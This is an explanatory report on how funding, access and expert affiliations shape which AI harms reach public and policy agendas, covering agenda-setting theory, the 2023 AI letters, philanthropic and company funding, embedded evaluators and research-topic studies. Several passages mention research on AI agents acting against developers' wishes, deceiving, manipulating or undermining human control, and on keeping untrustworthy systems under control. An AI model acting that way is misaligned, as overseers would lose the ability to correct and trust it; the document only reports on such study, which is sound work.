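# How expert input and funding shape which AI harms receive public and policy attention

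## Background: agendas, kinds of AI harm and kinds of expert

Agenda setting is the process by which people, news media and governments come to treat some issues as important and pass over others. Political scientists and communication researchers studied it for decades before artificial intelligence (AI) became a public issue. Signé (2026) observes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that policymakers face many complex problems with limited attention and resources. As a result, only some problems get onto government agendas, and some of those never lead to a policy.

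Many kinds of AI harm could receive public and policy attention. AI systems invent facts, infringe copyright and treat some groups of people unfairly. They can help people spread propaganda or break into computer networks, and some of the field's leading scientists think future systems could threaten human survival. Most voters and legislators can't judge all of these harms themselves, so they rely on experts, whose work depends on funding.

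The public agenda is the set of issues that people and the news media treat as important at a given time, while the policy agenda is the set that lawmakers and officials are actively working on. The two can differ widely. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes how debate about AI grew in Swedish newspapers while the country's parliament stayed relatively quiet and left most of the lawmaking to the European Union.

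### How issues reach an agenda

The best-known test of the news media's part in this comes from the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) reported interviews with 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate. Each voter named the two or three things that the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's campaign news. They then compared how much emphasis the media and the voters gave each issue. The correlation was .967 for prominent news items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. McCombs and Shaw summarised the idea by citing an earlier writer, Bernard Cohen,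 who held that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

They also tried to rule out other explanations. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the coverage of their favoured party, which suggests that voters weren't mainly noticing news about their own side. Few voters saw the campaign except through the news, so they and journalists were probably not reacting separately to the same events. The media were also unlikely to be following these voters' priorities, because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill.

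McCombs and Shaw said that correlations do not prove an agenda-setting effect. Their tables also name only five campaign issues, so the near-perfect figures rest on very few data points. The results varied by outlet too. For prominent items, the correlation was .96 for the *New York Times* but only .30 for *Time* and *Newsweek*. Later research, which Bruinsma and colleagues review, is mixed. Bennett and Iyengar argued in 2008 that Americans increasingly choose channels that suit their existing views, which could leave traditional media with little power to set a common agenda. In Sweden, Shehata and Strömbäck found that the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time, but they found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. If that holds for AI, a handful of articles about a narrow harm may have no effect on how important the public thinks that harm is.

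McCombs and Shaw took the content of the news as given, whereas *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) asked how problems get into the news. It argued that public attention is scarce, and that problems and the people who promote them compete for it. Each public arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can hold at once, and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Arenas are also linked, so success in one helps a problem succeed in others. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the result as a steep hierarchy in which a few problems reach "celebrity status", professionals, activists and interest groups keep a larger number alive, and most stay at the margins.

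The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to near-term harms. It is plausible largely because space of this kind is limited. But the limit applies to a newspaper as a whole, so a new story about human extinction could push out a story about property taxes rather than one about biased hiring software.

The standard account of how issues gain government attention comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three "streams" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*: the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop, and political conditions such as the national mood. An issue gets onto the policy agenda when the three streams come together during a brief opening, the "policy window".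 Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs", people who put time, energy and resources into changing the agenda, help this happen by tying a solution they already favour to a problem that has just become urgent.

A solution may therefore have to exist before policymakers notice the problem, because their attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can work out options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Money helps here, since an organisation that can pay people to draft proposals for years has one ready when a policy window opens, while a poorer organisation may have only a complaint. One weakness of the framework is that policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight, once a law has passed. Scholars have also cited Kingdon's book more than 30,000 times, and DeLeo and colleagues report the criticism that many of them use its vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean.

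### Catastrophic risk and near-term harm

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. It includes the risk of extinction, which many writers call existential risk. Near-term harm is harm that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as bias, misinformation, copyright infringement or false output. Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct output in ordinary use. False output, including invented facts or "hallucinations", is a failure of reliability.

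One of these definitions is based on the size of a harm and the other on its timing, so they overlap. A cyberattack that uses AI to steal one clinic's patient records is a near-term harm. The same methods could cause a catastrophe if used against a whole country's power grid, and the definition doesn't require a catastrophe to be far in the future. Misinformation is also hard to classify. Bruinsma and colleagues list political misinformation among short-term risks. But Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has listed the spread of dangerous content alongside engineered bioweapons as a pathway to "societal-scale" risk.

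In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the labels "near term" and "long term" for AI harms. They argue that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near term" understates how long they will last. "Long term" is probably wrong too, because systems that escape their operators' control could do serious damage within a decade. "Near term" also suggests short-sightedness, while "long term" suggests vision. They find "safety" misleading when people use it only for extinction, because someone whom the police stop because of a biased algorithm also has a safety problem.

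Counts of articles about each kind of harm depend partly on the judgement of the people who classify the articles. Bruinsma and colleagues asked three readers to sort Swedish opinion pieces. The readers put pieces about concrete, current problems under short-term risk and pieces about hypothetical or existential threats under long-term risk. The researchers considered using a cut-off in years but decided against it because opinion writers are rarely that specific.

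### The letters of 2023

By 2023, two groups of researchers had disagreed about these harms for some years. The AI safety community concentrates on controlling advanced systems and on severe risk, while the AI ethics community concentrates on fairness, accountability and present social harm. They come from different disciplines, and according to Bristow and colleagues, many of their members had hardly dealt with each other. That year, a series of public letters brought the disagreement into the news.

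The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs, and whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also wanted audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. The letter therefore covered near-term harms, though its most vivid lines were about loss of control.

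The letter's first reference was to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, criticised the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published on 31 March through the DAIR Institute, Timnit Gebru's research organisation. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a passage in which they endorse some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but complain that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow them.

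Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter promoted priorities that benefit the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. The institute's later conduct only partly fits that charge. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in a letter asking for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

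On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledges "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" but adds that the most severe ones are hard to raise. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas open to discussion in mainstream politics.

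This is close to a textbook example of agenda setting. In Kingdon's terms, the sentence gives governments a problem to think about without proposing a solution.

Within about a month, the editors of the science journal *Nature* answered with a piece headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Price criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk, taken from commercial aviation, of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. In Price's view, *Nature*'s editors could not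 have had the expertise to be that sure a disaster would not happen, and their attack on the scientists' motives made things worse.

Price considers the objection that this reasoning would require action on any sufficiently lurid story, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument works well against the advice to stop talking about such a disaster, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to talk about it, because a low bar for taking a risk seriously does not determine how many articles or hours of an official's time the risk deserves. Price recommends attending to both kinds of harm.

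The camps agree on more than the letters suggest. Bristow and colleagues find that both doubt technology companies' commitment to responsible development and support many of the same regulations. They think the camps' deepest disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Much of their other disagreement follows from that, including the dispute over whether money and attention for one cause come at the expense of the other.

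### Who pays the experts

Experts on AI fall into four groups according to who pays them:

- Company staff work for a firm that develops or sells AI. The executives who signed the extinction statement belong here, but so does Mitchell, who was chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face when criticising the pause letter.
- Company-funded outsiders work at a university, nonprofit or consultancy, while a company with a financial interest in AI pays for their work on it. They and company staff together make up the commercially funded experts.
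- Foundation-funded researchers depend on philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave it €3,531,696, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.
- Publicly funded academics live on government money, through university salaries and research grants.

Some people's careers span more than one of these groups. Mitchell had earlier overseen research on ethical AI at Google. Elon Musk, whose foundation funded the institute, also co-founded OpenAI, so philanthropic money can come from someone who has had commercial ties to the AI industry. It is also often unclear from a job title who funds a person's work. Bruinsma and colleagues sorted the writers of the Swedish articles they studied by affiliation into companies, nongovernmental organisations, politics and universities, with a further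 category for companies and universities combined. Under that scheme, a professor with a company grant can count only as an academic.

A funder's interest in a finding is a good reason to check it, but doesn't prove that the money biased it. For the founding study of agenda setting, McCombs and Shaw, who taught at a public university, had a grant from the National Association of Broadcasters, a trade group that had reason to welcome evidence that the media shape elections. Yet the study found that, for prominent items, CBS matched voters' priorities less closely than local newspapers did. Showing that the grant biased the finding would require a comparison with similar work that had a different sponsor. The question of bias becomes more pressing when officials depend on commercially funded experts for advice, because of the danger of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to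 serve the industry they should govern.

### Counts, shares and ratings

Salience means how much attention an issue gets. Researchers measure it as a count of mentions, as a share of all mentions or as a rating in a survey, and the choice can reverse the apparent result. Suppose that newspapers publish the following articles on AI harms, each about one kind of harm only:

| | Year one | Year two |
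|---|---|---|
| All articles on AI harms | 100 | 300 |
| Near-term harms | 80 (80%) | 180 (60%) |
| Catastrophic risk | 20 (20%) | 120 (40%) |

The share of articles on near-term harms falls from 80% to 60%, while their number more than doubles. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that newspapers cut their coverage of near-term harms. These harms make up a smaller part of the discussion relative to catastrophic risk, even though readers can now find more about them than before.

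Neither figure shows whether the warnings of catastrophe *caused* any change in coverage. That depends on what year two would have looked like without them. If newspapers would have run 300 articles on AI harms anyway, split as before, near-term harms would have had 240 articles instead of 180, so the warnings reduced their coverage by 60. If coverage grew only because of the warnings, near-term harms would have stayed at 80, so the warnings increased their coverage by 100.

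Whether a topic's share of coverage rises or falls also depends on the total it is measured against. If the newspapers print 10,000 articles a year on all subjects, near-term AI harms rise from 0.8% of all articles to 1.8%, even as their share of AI coverage falls.

The wording of a survey question can mislead in a similar way. The voters in Chapel Hill could name only two or three concerns, so a new worry tended to push an old one off the list. If an interviewer instead asks people to rate each harm from one to ten, every rating can go up at once.

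## Who pays for expert work on AI harms

Companies, foundations and governments all pay experts to study the harms of AI. Their spending is hard to compare because the totals can cover different periods and count different things. For example, a company may announce a sum for the next five years, while a foundation reports the grants it approved last month.

### Companies and governments

AI companies employ many of the people who study their systems, but they seldom publish what that research costs. Most of the spending figures that are public are for separate commitments. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate advanced AI. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026)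 reports that Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. Company money therefore funds work on job losses, which people already worry about, as well as work on catastrophic risk.

Government sums are smaller. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The fund's backers included two companies that sell AI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

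Some philanthropic wealth now consists of shares in AI companies. Olson puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, and the foundation also has the power to appoint the company's board. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, less than 1% of the value of its stake.

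### The $2.879 billion map

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the "AI doom" movement, published a map of funders of work on existential risk from AI. The map lists $2.879 billion in funding, of which about $2.034 billion, or 71%, is from Coefficient.

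The map combines past spending with projected spending, so its total is not a yearly budget. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing more people into the field. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, though part of that sum was still a forecast when it published the figure. The three years come to about $1.5 billion, roughly $500 million less than the map attributes to Coefficient, so the map's figure must cover more years or more kinds of grant.

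Yearly funding totals also depend on whether they count commitments or payments. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In its public donor list, Epoch AI records $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that amount. Counting commitments would put the whole $68 million in 2026, while counting payments would spread it over three years.

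Counting all of a foundation's giving would overstate its funding for AI work. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Only about a third of that was for AI, and global health takes a large part of the rest. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient and its main donors' foundation would give $4.5 billion over three years to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

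Weiss-Blatt left a further $868.4 million out of the map's total. Including it would have raised the total by 30%, to about $3.75 billion. Any such total also has to avoid double counting, because funders in this field give to one another. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026.

A single decision about what to include can change a funding total considerably. In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. The corrected totals were about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute's money came almost entirely from a cryptocurrency gift that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. The institute can spend that gift over many years, so the size of the gift is a poor guide to its annual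 budget.

These totals are now used in political arguments. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Grant totals can't establish that. Much of the money pays for technical work that few voters will come across. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, for example, is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. To show that funders created public distrust, Sacks would need evidence that people who saw the funded work came to trust AI less than they otherwise would have.

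### Foundations that fund work on near-term harms

Ten years ago, leading gifts for the two kinds of work were about the same size. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and $10 million from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to a fund for AI ethics and governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard.

The largest recent effort on near-term harms is Humanity AI, a coalition that ten foundations announced in October 2025. The ten, which include the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, committed $500 million over five years to subjects including democracy, education, work, culture and security. The table compares this commitment with the others as simple yearly averages.

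| Funder and purpose | Announced sum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and related work, 2025 | $351 million | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, the same work, 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Over $1 billion |
| Humanity AI, all its subjects | $500 million over five years | $100 million |
| Anthropic, capacity for evaluation | At least $1 billion over five years | At least $200 million |
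| Accenture, capacity for evaluation | At least $1 billion over five years | At least $200 million |

On these figures, Coefficient alone committed three and a half times as much in 2025 as Humanity AI's members will provide in an average year. It expects to commit about ten times as much in 2026, which would widen the gap in labelled philanthropy.

The gap in expert work is probably smaller than the gap in labelled funding. A university that pays a law professor to study copyright, or a civil rights group that investigates a biased algorithm, may never report the cost as AI funding. Some funding labelled as safety also addresses existing harms, such as cyberattacks. But labelled funding supports organisations that work on AI full time and have staff ready when there is a chance to change policy.

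### How grants shape a field

The simplest way for a funder to influence expert opinion is to choose which questions to pay for. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists a $750,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Federation of American Scientists to investigate what AI means for global risk. The federation later presented a report on the subject with the institute, whose president described AI as a "force multiplier" across nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers. Nothing suggests that the institute dictated the findings. But if the grant had been for investigating hiring software, the federation would have written a report on that and lent its reputation to that subject instead.

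Grants also draw people in from other fields. Coefficient recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient also looks for people to found new organisations, "especially among staff currently working at frontier AI companies", and encourages existing grantees to request more funding. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

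The field has grown quickly as a result. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all AI safety work cost about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets the foundation act quickly, but it also means that a few people can decide which lines of research expand.

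Each new position adds someone who can write papers, brief officials and speak to journalists about catastrophic risk, so the balance of views experts express can shift even if no expert changes their mind.

This doesn't show that the experts are wrong, and funders also respond to experts' concerns. Coefficient says it is spending faster partly because many experts now think AI could transform the world within a few years. If a danger is serious and too few people study it, a funder who enlarges the field is correcting a mistake. The number of people who work on a risk is weak evidence of its size, since more funding would raise that number whether the risk was large or small.

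### Effective altruism donors and Anthropic

Many of the donors and researchers in this field belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. Forlini and Nolan (2026) explain in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents believed AI could both bring great benefits and destroy humanity, and took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

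Some of the movement's main donors also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on existential risk, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Money now also goes from Anthropic to the movement. According to Olson, Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and about half of its employees take part in a donation-matching programme. The company added three dollars for each dollar that early staff gave.

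A rise in Anthropic's share price can increase the budgets of nonprofits that study the dangers of Anthropic's products. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since listed, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand. Only some of this money will go to work on AI, but Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth.

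The dependence would hurt most in an AI market crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading laboratories are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter put the chance at 10% or more. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, so their giving could shrink at the same time as that of company staff. Another comment was that this might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That reasoning fits catastrophic risk better than bias or false output, since people would keep using existing systems. Anton Leicht, whose argument appears in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, wants the field to diversify its funding before the new money arrives.

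Critics draw opposite conclusions from these ties. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies, while officials in the Trump administration accuse it of spreading "doom" that would hold American AI back. The shareholdings fit the first charge better, because halting AI would destroy the value of the donors' own shares.

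Many of these shareholders don't expect to keep the money, though. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* reports that Coefficient has promised some of its future gains to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Donors who give their gains away don't profit personally, but they still have a reason to hope the shares go up if they want to buy more nets. If the ties do bias grantmaking, the most likely sign would be too little support for proposals that would badly damage Anthropic, such as a long halt to development. The ties give donors much less reason to avoid research on catastrophic risk in general.

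### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside experts can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

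Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Accenture meets the criteria less clearly. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when clients trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

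Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) learn what METR concluded and that Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, but they can't check most of the reasoning. The assessment covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

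By contrast, for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models to study the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because the speed of a company's research is more commercially sensitive than many safety findings. If so, outsiders will find it hardest to check claims about harms when the evidence is also valuable to competitors.

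*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those staff also work. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

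METR has been open about these ties and about the redactions, which is some evidence that it isn't protecting Anthropic. But it lacks the legal authority of bank examiners, whom Amodei gave as a precedent, and examines Anthropic under an agreement with the company.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control.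 Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

The assessors also have different sources of income. Transluce is a nonprofit, while Goodfire is a start-up that raised money from investors, including Anthropic, in 2025. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and is glad the pilot is happening at all, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

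The terms of access also affect which harms experts study. Apollo's and Transluce's projects concern loss of control, deception and manipulation, and METR's assessment concerned the pace of AI research. None of this work covers copyright or biased decisions. Researchers can study some of those harms from outside once a product is on sale, so they have less need for a team inside the company. But if a company gives access mainly for work on control, that work will still be better informed than research on how the company obtained its training data.

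### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff researchers at AI companies have the closest access and the most to lose from criticising their employers. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the news site Vox reported them. Staff still depend on the company for salaries, computing power and permission to publish.

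On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

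The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

The messages and rules at issue remain private, so the public can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have been responding to a real breach of confidentiality. A company that holds dangerous technical information needs rules about who can share it, and an employee's good intentions don't make every disclosure safe. But whatever OpenAI's motive, cautious employees will say less if talking to an outside evaluator in the wrong way can end a career and it's unclear which ways are wrong.

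That would weaken the evaluators too. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, under protocols that include discussions with employees. Those discussions are only useful if employees feel free to describe problems the assessors don't know to ask about.

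## Which harms company and university research studies

Funding and access affect public debate largely by influencing what researchers publish. A reporter asking how often chatbots give wrong medical advice, or an official estimating this for a minister, needs a study that has measured it. Without one, they can quote a lawsuit, an anecdote or a company's press office, but opponents can dismiss these more easily.

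Companies can afford more research than universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent as much on DeepMind as the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI, $1.5 billion. Färber and Tampakis found that papers involving companies also had significantly more citations and online attention than papers from universities alone, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

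### Papers from five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities study. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers by Anthropic, so the researchers gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites.

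Papers often have authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. After this adjustment, company papers still had far more influence on other researchers:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
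| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Google DeepMind had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. Topic doesn't fully explain the companies' lead, because even after adjusting for it, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. OpenAI's citation total should be higher, because the data lack one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

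To find research on safety and reliability, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "risk" and "alignment", then used an OpenAI model to remove false matches. This left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories. The 2025 paper doesn't report checking these labels against human judgement. About one in six company papers were in this set, compared with one in eight university papers, so companies weren't neglecting safety and reliability as a whole.

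Pre-deployment research studies a model in the laboratory before release, while post-deployment research studies its effects once people use it. The companies' most-cited safety work was on alignment and testing, which are mostly pre-deployment subjects. University work was much more prominent in ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies' attention to bias has declined.

Attention to ethics held up better in the field as a whole. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The number of ethics papers, including those on bias and privacy, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while their share of the total stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking that of ethics papers. But at the seven general conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

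### Eight risk areas

Strauss and colleagues also searched all their papers for terms linked to eight areas where they consider deployed AI especially risky. The table gives their counts and the ratios calculated from them. The last column gives the share of matching papers that are also in the safety and reliability set.

| Risk area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper | In the safety set |
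|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Commercial (advertising, hiring) | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Behavioural (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 55% |
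| All eight | 220 | 70 | 3.1 | About 39% |

Across all generative AI research, universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper, so a higher ratio in one area means universities gave it relatively more attention. (The study's text gives the usual ratio as 2.5, which is the figure for papers outside the safety set.) Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to misinformation and medicine than universities did. But about 1.6% of company papers were on accuracy, twice the universities' 0.8%. Both groups published too little on copyright to be compared, even though it was by then the subject of nearly 30 lawsuits against AI developers.

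Company papers can receive more citations than university papers even in an area where companies publish little. The nine company papers on medicine had 1,239 citations, while the 53 university papers had 880.

The study's best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers (67) and 6% of university papers (217) cover these eight areas. The counts are slightly lower than the sums of the table's rows, perhaps because a few papers match more than one list of terms. Both percentages are shares of *all* generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. Strauss's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), mistakenly treats the company figure as a share of safety papers when it states that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns. If the percentages in the table's last column apply equally to both groups, the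 eight areas made up roughly 12% of the companies' safety papers and 19% of the universities'.

The keywords also don't reliably identify post-deployment research. A paper on predicting share prices with a language model would match "finance" without studying any harm. A laboratory test of whether a model flatters people would count as behavioural even if no customer took part.

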